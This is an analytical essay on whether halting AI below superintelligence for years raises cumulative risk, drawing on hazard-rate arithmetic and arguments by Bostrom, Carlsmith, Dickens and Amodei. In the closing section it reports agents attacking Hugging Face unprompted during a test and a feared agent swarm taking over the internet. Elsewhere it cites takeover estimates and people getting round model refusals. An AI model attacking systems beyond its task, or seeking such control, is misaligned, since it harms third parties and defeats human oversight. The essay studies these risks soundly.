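# Does holding AI below superintelligence for years leave the world in a more dangerous state?

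## What the interim period is, and why time spent in it matters

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It does not yet exist, and a number of researchers want governments to prevent its development for years because they fear that its makers could not control it. The interim period is the time before superintelligence exists when AI is already powerful enough to add to the risk of catastrophe. During this period, people can use existing AI to try to make a pathogen or break into a power grid, capable models spread to careless or hostile owners, and rivalry between states continues. A longer delay means more years of these dangers, so whether it makes the world safer depends on how large the danger is each year and what benefits the delay brings.

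Suppose that in January 2027 a coalition of governments halts advances in AI capability for ten years. Inspectors monitor the large data centres, and no company may train a model more capable than the best one that existed when the agreement was signed. Nobody has to switch off existing models, so hospitals, banks, software firms and armies keep using models at the permitted level, as do many private individuals, a few of whom mean harm.

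Real proposals take roughly this form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". This depends on those applications staying safe, and a model that looks safe in its first year of use may look different in its tenth, after users have found out more of what it can do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040, which would make the interim about fourteen years long.

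The coalition's agreement is a full pause if it binds every actor able to build more capable AI, and a partial pause if it binds only some developers or countries while others continue. In a partial pause, the coalition's models stop improving while the best models in the world continue to improve, and someone outside the coalition may build superintelligence before the ten years are over.

### State risk and transition risk

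A state risk comes from being in a condition and accumulates with the time spent in it. A cyclist who rides home without lights every winter evening runs a small risk on each trip, so his total risk grows the longer he keeps doing it. A transition risk comes from passing into a new condition, as when a patient goes under a general anaesthetic for an operation. Her risk does not accumulate while she waits, and a year's delay may reduce it if the surgeon uses the time to practise.

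The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, which also cites an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. Bostrom discusses it in chapter 14 and calls the one-off kind "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord later took up the idea in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), using the term "transition risk".

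McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applies the distinction between state risks and transition risks to delay. He treats the creation of superintelligence as a transition, and delaying it lowers the transition risk by giving researchers more time to work out how to make it safe. But state risks keep accumulating during the delay, and other dangerous technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, may bring transitions of their own before any superintelligence exists to help with them.

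Human inventions can create state risks as well as transition risks. The danger from nuclear weapons did not end once the first bombs existed, and McAleese lists nuclear war among the risks that build up year by year. A widely available model that can help a novice with a pathogen would be the same sort of danger. The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk probably lies in transitions, because state risks correlate with natural risks and step (transition) risks with man-made ones. But sorting risks by origin doesn't work for the interim period, because living beside powerful AI for ten years is a state, even though building superintelligence may be a transition risk.

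In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was on the whole relaxed about waiting. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion from a reading group on the book, he took the state risks of "our pre-AI situation" to be low relative to the step risk from AI. He may have been right, but the interim period is no longer a pre-AI situation, so his judgement does not carry over to it without fresh evidence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a related criticism of a growing economics literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which cannot be right if any risky technology already exists.

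### Adding up the years

To compare dangers that accumulate, one needs a rate. The hazard rate is the probability per year of a stated catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those n years is whatever remains:

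1 − (1 − h)^n

| Hazard rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1% a year | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |

When the annual risk is low and the period is short, the cumulative risk is roughly the annual risk multiplied by the number of years. Over thirty years, a 1% annual risk comes to 26% rather than 30%, because a first catastrophe can happen in a given year only if none has happened before. Over the fourteen years to 2040, the three annual rates give cumulative risks of 1.4%, 6.8% and 13.1%.

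These rates are not estimates, but they cover a range across which the case for delay could plausibly flip. McAleese collects some guesses at the danger from advanced AI itself: Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, and figures of 18% and 5% from two expert surveys. Compared with these figures, a 1% risk from ten years of waiting is modest, while a 9.6% risk might cancel the whole benefit of delay.

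*What is existential security?*, a post on Ord's book, argues that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees an existential catastrophe eventually if it stays constant. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 69 years. At 0.1%, that takes about 690 years. The same yearly risk can therefore make a permanent halt look hopeless and a ten-year halt look low-risk, so arguments against a permanent halt do not carry over to a ten-year one.

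All of this assumes that h stays constant, which there is little reason to expect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of their paper, let the rate vary. They write the probability of surviving to a given date as e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard rate curve up to that date. (They call X "cumulative risk", so thirty years at 1% gives a cumulative risk of 0.30, which corresponds to about 26% in the table.) In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so freezing technology freezes the hazard for good. In the ten-year scenario, the hazard can still change because the coalition has stopped only one technology. Laboratory equipment keeps getting cheaper, programmers find better ways to use the permitted models, and stolen copies accumulate in places that no inspector visits.

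Whether the annual hazard rises or falls during the interim matters at least as much as where it starts. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, reaching 1% in the tenth year, the total risk over the ten years is 5.4%, more than five times what it would be if the hazard stayed at 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the opposite case, in which safety policies and tools improve independently of technology and reduce the hazard by a factor of 1/(1 + t)², with t in years. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls along that curve, the total risk stays below 1% however long the interim lasts.

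The formula also assumes that the danger in one year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years, but in reality it does. A thief who copies a model's parameters in year two still has them in year nine, and a war can raise the danger for a decade. A near miss, though, may frighten governments into paying for defences they had refused to fund.

Because the true annual risk of catastrophe is unknown, estimates for different years are also linked. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. If ten years then pass without a catastrophe, she should raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 52%. The change is small because a decade without catastrophe is likely at either rate. Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials to pin down a probability of one in a hundred, and nobody can run such trials for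 existential risks. Every hazard rate for the interim period is therefore a judgement based on indirect evidence. Some of these judgements can still be better than others, but readers have reason to be suspicious of very precise figures.

### What a yearly figure is a figure of

People who argue about the interim period often quote an annual risk without saying what they are comparing it with. The figure could be the total risk in a year of the interim, the part of that risk that AI adds, or the part that superintelligence would remove. These three amounts can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows.

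Suppose the total hazard during the interim is 0.5% a year, compared with 0.4% in the same world without powerful AI and 0.2% with a safe superintelligence. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points, and superintelligence would remove 0.3. These differences matter for two separate decisions, neither of which can be made from the 0.5% total. A government deciding whether to restrict the models already in use should consider the 0.1 points, which is the most that withdrawing them could remove. A government deciding whether to end the delay should weigh the 0.3 points against the danger of building superintelligence.

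AI's contribution to the hazard rate could even be negative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the same state of technology can give many people the ability to engineer pathogens and also provide the means to detect new diseases and develop vaccines. The hazard rate reflects only the net effect. McAleese treats an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what its makers intend, as powerful enough almost by definition to eliminate all further risks, so the 0.2 in the example becomes zero. That is a large assumption, but it matters little for asteroids and volcanoes over ten years, because McAleese takes from Ord a total natural risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per decade. Nearly all the risk that superintelligence could usefully remove during a short interim is therefore caused by humans.

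It also matters which catastrophe a yearly figure refers to. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, Ord described two examples to Fitch: a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and cannot be dislodged. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors would very likely recover.

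The annual risk of mass death therefore can't be used as the annual risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack with millions of victims at 1% a year, and thinks one such attack in fifty would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Their existential risk from that source is 0.02% a year. Over ten years this comes to 0.2%, compared with 9.6% for mass death. The result depends heavily on the one-in-fifty estimate, which is also the part with the least evidence. Counting deaths would also miss a lasting tyranny that arrived with few of them. And a disaster that is not existential may still make an existential one more likely. Ord suggested to Fitch that perhaps a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if war between great powers could be ruled out.

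The smaller catastrophe still matters. A government has every reason to prevent a hundred million deaths, whatever they mean for the long-term future. But a delay that is bad on one measure may be good on the other, so an argument has to use the same measure throughout.

### Where AI stands in autumn 2026

As of October 2026 nobody has built superintelligence, but whether AI is still sub-transformative depends on the test. Sub-transformative AI has dangerous and useful abilities but has not yet remade the economy, science or the balance of power. McAleese uses the customary definition of transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By that test it has not arrived, and Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, thought it likely a decade away. Judging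 AI by its abilities gives a more worrying answer. In August 2022 McAleese did not consider the systems of the day a major source of existential risk, partly because they lacked the general abilities needed to read and understand scientific papers or to plan and interpret experiments. The frontier models of 2026, the most capable in existence, do much of this. People who expect economic upheaval to follow soon after such abilities will say that the transformation has begun but does not yet show in the statistics. On that view, a pause signed now would freeze AI at a more dangerous level than the word "sub-transformative" suggests.

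People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about delay. Some hold that a long delay adds danger, because the hazards of the interim accumulate while the one technology that could end them remains unavailable. Bostrom (2026) comes close to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. However, he reasons there from the interests of people now alive and, as he notes in the paper's forum posting, leaves the minimising of existential risk for another occasion. Others, including Scher and colleagues, hold that delay is worth its interim danger, because building superintelligence too early would be worse than anything the delay is likely to bring. Still others think that ordinary defences, such as vaccines, secure software and controls on dangerous materials, can keep the period safe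 without superintelligence.

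## The view that a long delay adds danger

Critics who think that a long delay adds danger have their strongest case in an argument with four premises:

1. AI near the present frontier raises the annual hazard rate.
2. The added hazard persists or grows while governments hold development still.
3. An aligned superintelligence would cut the hazard rate sharply.
4. Waiting does not reduce the transition risk fast enough to compensate for the hazard that accumulates in the meantime.

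If all four claims are true, a longer delay means a higher total risk. The argument depends on the claims about superintelligence and the pace of safety research. It would still work without the claim about existing AI if other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, were large enough, and older versions of the argument did not include that claim.

Only the claim about existing AI is mainly empirical. Researchers can test how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory and count break-ins by AI agents, although turning these results into a yearly probability of catastrophe takes judgement. The claim that the hazard lasts or grows is partly empirical, because people can observe how quickly capabilities spread today, but nobody has observed a ten-year halt. The claims about what an aligned superintelligence would do and how fast research will lower the transition risk are forecasts.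 No such system exists, and nobody can measure the transition risk even now. Supporters of delay can therefore accept the best-supported part of the argument without changing their position.

There is good reason to think the danger could grow during a halt. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, pointed out that if a model were stolen and became widely available, it would be hard to rule out its becoming more dangerous later. Programmers can improve a finished model without a new training run, so a treaty on training wouldn't stop them. But Karnofsky took this as a reason for caution about training even slightly bigger models. The risk that a model will become more dangerous after release is a reason to regret having built it, and it supports building the next one only if the claim about aligned superintelligence also holds.

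The hazard also depends on what people do about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues this in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. If he is right, the hazard in the fifth year of a halt depends partly on decisions made in the first four.

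### Bostrom on the danger near AGI

Bostrom gives the fullest recent statement of the worry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers how the world's death rate might change around the time when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) becomes possible but is not yet fully deployed. Specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons, or make vast swarms of autonomous drones possible. AI could also destabilise politics and people's shared understanding of what is true, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to cause a major war.

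Most people who die today die of ageing and other medical conditions, so Bostrom reasons that a large fall in the death rate would have to come from new treatments. Those must pass long clinical trials and then take further years to reach most of the world. He concludes that if the death rate changes dramatically around that time, it is more likely to rise than fall. He counts this as a reason to keep any wait short once AI has dangerous applications.

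Bostrom claims that a dramatic change, if one came, would probably be for the worse, but he does not estimate how likely one is. His claim is convincing over a year or two, since a pathogen can spread in weeks and a drug trial takes much longer. It is weaker over a ten-year halt, because new treatments would have more time to get through trials and into use, and he accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies could justify a considerably longer wait. He also measures outcomes throughout by deaths among people now alive, so in his calculation a cure for heart disease can offset a war, although it cannot offset the war's effect on existential risk.

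Even on that measure, the interim danger has to be enormous before it changes Bostrom's advice much. When he doubles background mortality in one of his models, so that an extra 2.5% of people die every year (about 200 million at today's population), the best pause is only modestly shorter.

He thinks waiting brings too little safety because of how he expects research to go. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, he expects their progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A ten-year halt at the level of 2026 would do nearly the opposite, because safety researchers would spend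 the decade without the system they most needed to study.

### How a pause could misfire

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some, such as discrediting people who warned of a catastrophe that never came, have little to do with interim danger. The relevant ones fall into two groups, depending on whether the pause works.

A pause observed everywhere would still prolong the world's exposure to the risks of existing AI and to other risks that more advanced AI might have helped reduce. The pause might also cause a recession, which would make people more likely to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of resources. Even an agreement that everyone obeys could lead to conflict if some governments wrongly accuse others of cheating.

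The remaining arguments are about incomplete pauses. Work could continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian to military control, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater danger of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Signatories to an agreement could run covert programmes. A public campaign for a pause might even intensify the race by showing governments how much AI matters strategically.

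Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but attaches no probability to any of them. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he allows that a failed campaign might do some good, such as by bringing more money to safety research. The list is useful for anyone drafting a treaty, but fourteen possibilities of unknown likelihood do not show that a pause would probably go badly, since one could list as many things that might go wrong without a pause.

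Supporters of delay can also reply more directly that if AI work moves to a country outside the agreement, the problem is that the country did not pause. This shows that a pause may fail, not that a successful pause is dangerous. That is true, but a government can only attempt a pause, not guarantee its success, so a decision to attempt one has to weigh the possible failures by how likely and how harmful they are. Karnofsky made this point about advocacy in 2023, when he warned that a campaign for a pause might produce only a partial one.

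Some of the failures may be avoidable. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause in which one leading company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. That would limit how far the work could shift to less careful developers. It would do less about covert programmes, because a company can respond only to training runs it knows about.

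### Two earlier calculations

The argument predates current AI models. A state risk gives people a reason to hurry, but only towards a condition in which the risk is lower. McAleese takes another argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the order in which technologies arrive. Humanity has to survive the transition to superintelligence whenever it comes, but if aligned superintelligence comes before advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, it can help humanity survive those too. If it comes last, humanity has to survive the others unaided first.

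Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to quantify this danger in *Differential Technological Development*. It started from a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safely developed AI would make those other risks negligible as soon as it arrived.

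In this model, getting advanced AI five years sooner removes about 0.8 percentage points of other risk. Speeding up therefore lowers the total risk as long as it raises the risk from AI by less than 0.8 points, about a sixth of the original 5%. The post assumes that twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Under that assumption, each year of research removes 0.125 points of AI risk, but each year of waiting adds 0.16 points of other risk, so faster AI makes extinction slightly less likely.

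A small change in assumptions would reverse this result. If fifteen years of research halved the risk, each year would reduce it by 0.167 points, and waiting would be slightly better. The post concludes that the net effect of faster progress is unclear, and expresses little confidence in the survey figures. Open Philanthropy also varied the ratio between AI risk and all other risks. If AI risk were a tenth of the rest, speeding up progress by one year would have to raise AI risk by nearly 12% in relative terms to cancel the benefit. If AI risk were ten times the rest, an increase of about 0.1% would be enough.

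Assuming that the danger is spread evenly over time works poorly for a short delay. According to the post, the risks from future technologies probably start low, peak once the technology has advanced, and may fall again as defences improve. A technology that would arrive after superintelligence anyway adds no danger to the years before superintelligence. However, the survey's estimates of non-AI risks do not show how AI short of superintelligence might add to those risks, which is the hazard this argument depends on.

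In 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. He compared this reduction with the state risks, using Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and smaller figures for natural pandemics and other natural disasters. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the reduction from a year of research. McAleese writes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

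McAleese finds a stronger reason for haste in the dangers that other technologies may bring. Only a few governments have ever been able to build nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology might one day enable almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe, and people might not be able to manage that world without help. Using Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, he estimates the existential risk from other technologies at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that accelerating AI might be right if the risk from other technologies is higher than the risk from AI or is growing.

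His own figures are less evenly balanced than that suggests. What matters for a delay is the danger that each year adds, and 8% spread over a century is about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the gain he expects from a year of alignment research. Set beside Open Philanthropy's example, the numbers look like this:

| | Open Philanthropy's example | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk from AI | 5% | 50% |
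| Years of research needed to halve it | 20 | 25 |
| Risk removed by a year of research | 0.125 points | 1 point |
| Other risk added by a year of waiting | 0.16 points | about 0.08 points |

The two sources assume nearly the same relative pace of safety research. They reach different conclusions mainly because one starts from a 5% risk and the other from 50%, and halving a large risk removes far more danger than halving a small one. These figures give readers some reason to fear a delay if they think superintelligence built soon would probably be safe, but very little if they think the risk is about 50%.

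Alignment also matters because an earlier superintelligence removes the interim hazard only if it is aligned. If the chance of that is one half and the hazard is 0.5% a year, arriving a year earlier removes only about 0.25 percentage points of risk, because in the other half of cases a misaligned superintelligence causes a catastrophe anyway. McAleese's rule is to speed up if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% to existential risk, but with his own 50% starting risk, the threshold should be nearer 2%.

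McAleese did not consider the AI of 2022 a major danger, so his figures leave out the risk from AI during the delay. The modern version of the argument must therefore meet a demanding threshold. To reverse his result, that risk would have to supply nearly all of the missing 2% a year, counting only existential risk and not the risk of a terrible attack from which the world recovers. His figures do not support waiting for centuries, because he expects research to run into diminishing returns while other technologies grow more dangerous. He also thinks governments could avoid much of the dilemma by slowing those technologies too, but the ten-year halt would stop only AI.

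### The slowdown debate of late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies came out in favour of slowing down. Opponents of delay could have responded with the four-premise argument, but they mostly made other arguments. The critics in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) objected that a freeze would lock in the lead of the largest firms, or that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the fears of AI going rogue. Of the objections about market power and China, only the one about China bears on catastrophe, and it is an objection to a partial pause.

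In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" and that a pause now would probably end in an AI winter, a long collapse of investment after which progress would depend on slowly improving hardware. wolajacy mainly fears losing superintelligence for good, but the argument also implies that a delay planned for ten years might last much longer, with the danger growing throughout. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that is unlikely because people would hardly forget a technology with so much to offer.

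The companies used parts of the argument. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and lists defence against cyber threats among the benefits. But a model that is better at defence falls far short of a superintelligence that ends the danger, and the same statement proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Amodei called for slower progress in September, but in November he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes it can be built safely.

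Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. Lifland concludes that the wait must be longer, while an opponent of delay can agree that progress is slow and conclude that waiting brings too little to be worth its dangers. They can still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at the present level of risk.

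Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, wants to slow AI development, but he also fears what would happen if companies built very powerful AI and then held it back. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. But in an interview excerpted by thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says there is a good chance that the systems being held back, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen.

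Theft is a problem for Bostrom's plan of hurrying to AGI and pausing there, because a thief would have the most to gain in the same months that researchers would learn the most from a pause. Bostrom's answer is to keep the pause short. Christiano would probably slow down now, before AGI exists, and use the time to build the security and governance that a later pause would need.

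## The view that delay is worth its interim danger

Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a halt would leave today's models in use. The case for delay therefore compares holding AI near its present level with letting it advance. A world without AI, where nobody can ask a model for help with a cyberattack, is no longer an option.

Misuse of existing models is a danger with or without a delay, at least until somebody builds a superintelligence that can prevent it. Without a delay, the interim period is shorter but grows more dangerous as the models improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk from today's AI is 0.3% a year. Without a delay, it rises by 0.3 percentage points each year, and superintelligence arrives after four years. The total risk over those four years is about 3.0%, the same as over ten years at a steady 0.3%.

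A ten-year halt still adds to the interim danger, because AI starts to improve again when the halt ends and the world then goes through the four rising years anyway. The total interim danger comes to about 5.8%. The halt is worth it only if people use the ten years to make what follows safer by about 3 percentage points, or 0.3 points per year.

### Carlsmith's threshold

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this kind of calculation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He first considers an idealised slowdown that binds every relevant actor, has no side effects beyond slower technology, and starts and stops whenever there is good reason. Even then, existential risk from other sources accumulates during the wait.

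Carlsmith puts that background risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century without AI, rounding up from Ord's estimate of about 6%. He then assumes, in favour of haste, that a safe superintelligence would remove all of it. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from a misaligned superintelligence by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the concern is the deaths of people now alive, about 0.75% of whom die each year, the threshold is nearer 1 point. Carlsmith thinks research could meet either threshold quite easily for some years, though maybe not for decades, if the risk of losing control starts out moderately high.

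That judgement is a guess, as are the earlier estimates of what research achieves. McAleese's estimate of 1 point a year is ten times the lower threshold, while Open Philanthropy's estimate of 0.125 points is only slightly above it.

How long delay remains worthwhile depends on how quickly researchers run out of easy ways to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year then removes 2 percentage points, and the tenth removes only about 0.8. With no delay, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. The table shows how waiting changes that chance at different levels of background hazard, again assuming that a safe superintelligence would remove that hazard.

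| Background hazard | Years for which waiting still helps | Chance of a good outcome after a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 29 | 92% |
| 0.5% a year | 14 | 88% |
| 1% a year | 8 | 84% |
| 2% a year | 2 | 76% |

Carlsmith's largest doubt about his conclusion concerns the background risk. His 0.1% figure describes a world without AI, but a world that pauses would contain powerful AI, and he accepts that its background risk might be significantly higher. AI may give more people dangerous biological abilities faster than defences improve. He guesses that the first, easiest gains from alignment research would still outweigh the added danger.

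That guess looks reasonable for a delay of a few years. In the example, a ten-year halt is still better than none if the background figure is ten times his, although its last two years do slightly more harm than good. The halt is worse than none if the figure is twenty times his. So the doubt matters a great deal for long delays, and settling it requires an estimate of how much danger AI itself adds, which his calculation does not provide.

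Other considerations make the doubt less serious. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years after a safe superintelligence were still dangerous, in which case less of the background risk counts against waiting. People might also use weaker AI tools to reduce that risk during the slowdown. And if AI raises the biological danger as it improves, he takes that as one argument for starting any pause earlier.

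### When to stop waiting

The same reasoning counts against supporters of delay who want near certainty before anyone proceeds. Carlsmith says some advocates talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the risk of misalignment were 1% or less, and sometimes suggest lifting it only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. He thinks such high absolute standards are a mistake because the world faces other risks in the meantime.

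Once the remaining risk from superintelligence is 1%, even perfect research can remove only 1 more percentage point. Waiting adds about that much risk in ten years if the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and in two years if it is 0.5%.

Carlsmith would also prefer restrictions at each new level of AI to a single long pause. Developers could move to the next level once they had met the safety standards for it. They could study real systems as they went, and use AI to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. A coalition that froze AI at the level of January 2027 for ten years would give up part of that benefit, so his optimism about the pace of research does not fully apply to it.

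He thinks governments could sustain a halt for a few years but doubts they could do so for decades, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a secret improvement in algorithms. In less idealised conditions, he worries that restraint might concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he accepts that these harms could outweigh its benefits. He still wants governments to build the means of stopping now, so that they can use it if stronger evidence of danger appears. In his view, opponents who admit that humanity might need restraint to survive, but still reject it, have no plan for surviving if that turns out to be true.

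### Why haste could bring the biological danger forward

Carlsmith treats the biological danger as a downside of delay that accumulates while the world waits. Dickens, in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that hurrying makes the danger worse. He disputes the claim that people should build aligned superintelligence quickly because it would protect them from engineered pathogens.

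His main argument is that AI speeds up science in general, and he sees no way to advance biology without humanity also learning the facts someone would need to build the worst pathogens. This argument doesn't depend on any model helping a terrorist. He does think that people can get around a model's refusals, and that even if the leading developer prevented this, at least one competitor probably would not, but he calls these issues minor.

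Dickens claims that in 2026 even a leading biologist who wanted to kill everyone could not do it, because the necessary knowledge does not exist. He expects that humanity would acquire it within about a hundred years without AI. If AI produces a hundred years of progress in a decade, humanity will have that knowledge by 2036, even if every model refuses every dangerous request.

He concedes that 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, since AI scientists could be more careful than human ones. But the same scientific progress would take a tenth of the time. Governments would have less time to identify each danger and respond, and less time would pass between experts foreseeing a dangerous technology and amateurs being able to use it.

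The period of biological danger from AI begins when AI can speed up biology and ends when superintelligence can eliminate the danger, which Dickens thinks would require it to control nearly everything. Hurrying would keep this period short only if developers got from the first kind of AI to the second very quickly, and they would then have little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. If they go slowly, the biological danger lasts longer. Dickens concludes that biological risk from AI is lowest in the worlds where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

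The dilemma weakens the case for haste, but a halt would not fully solve the biological problem, because scientists would keep using the permitted models. If those models only doubled the speed of biology, ten years of halt would bring twenty years of progress instead of a hundred. That would keep dangerous knowledge out of reach for the decade if it lay fifty years away, but not if it lay fifteen years away. Dickens's "within the next hundred years" covers both cases. The faster progress would still come after the halt, so governments would need to use the halt to prepare.

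### Objections to Dickens's argument

Readers raised several objections under the post. One wrote that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the development of any means to manage it. A commenter gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. If defenders get such a model even slightly before attackers do, they can patch the flaws first.

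Dickens anticipates part of this. He says the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen is now close to zero, so the danger will rise once science makes it possible, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. But this doesn't establish how much the danger would rise. Good defences could keep it tiny, and a ten-year delay has to be judged by how much danger it avoids. The software example doesn't settle the question either, because a company can send out a patch far faster than anyone can test and manufacture a vaccine. A commenter who expects defenders to win in cybersecurity was much less hopeful about biology, and thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19.

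Another objection was that the ability to make a world-ending pathogen is not close to zero. The commenter suspected that states have had this ability for decades and have not used it because none of them wants to. This is a guess, as is Dickens's claim to the contrary. If the commenter is right, general scientific progress matters less than Dickens supposes, and the main question is how many more people gain the ability. Some of them might want to use it, and a further comment mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The help that models give to small groups would then matter more, as would the offence-defence balance that Dickens sets aside.

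A commenter also compared AI to the internet, which they guessed had at least quadrupled this sort of risk by helping people find dangerous ideas, technical information and accomplices. They suggested that, by Dickens's reasoning, someone in 1995 should have wanted to shut the internet down. But Dickens argues only that faster AI is a bad way to reduce biological risk, and says he has no well-informed view on whether biology research does harm on balance.

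The most useful objection was that governments and companies can choose what AI does as well as how fast it improves. They could gather data and train models for defence, or use AI to watch for early signs of a biological attack. The commenter who proposed this broadly agreed with Dickens and thought such measures could gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount. Many of the measures need only today's models, so a coalition could pursue them during a halt, and to that extent the objection makes delay look safer.

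### Insiders who want to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a short delay could now greatly improve safety. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

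If he is right, a year of continued progress is itself much more dangerous than a year at the present level. Deciding whether to delay requires comparing the two, and any calculation that counts interim danger only against delay omits that comparison.

Amodei says a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so doing alignment research on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

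Amodei disagrees here with Bostrom, who would hurry to AGI because he expects safety researchers to learn most once they have it. If Amodei is right, researchers already have systems worth studying for a year or two, and slowing down sooner would waste less of their time than Bostrom fears. Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he is well placed to know what researchers can learn from them. He gives no figure for the reduction in risk, but a fall of only 5 percentage points over two years would justify the wait even with a background hazard of 2% a year.

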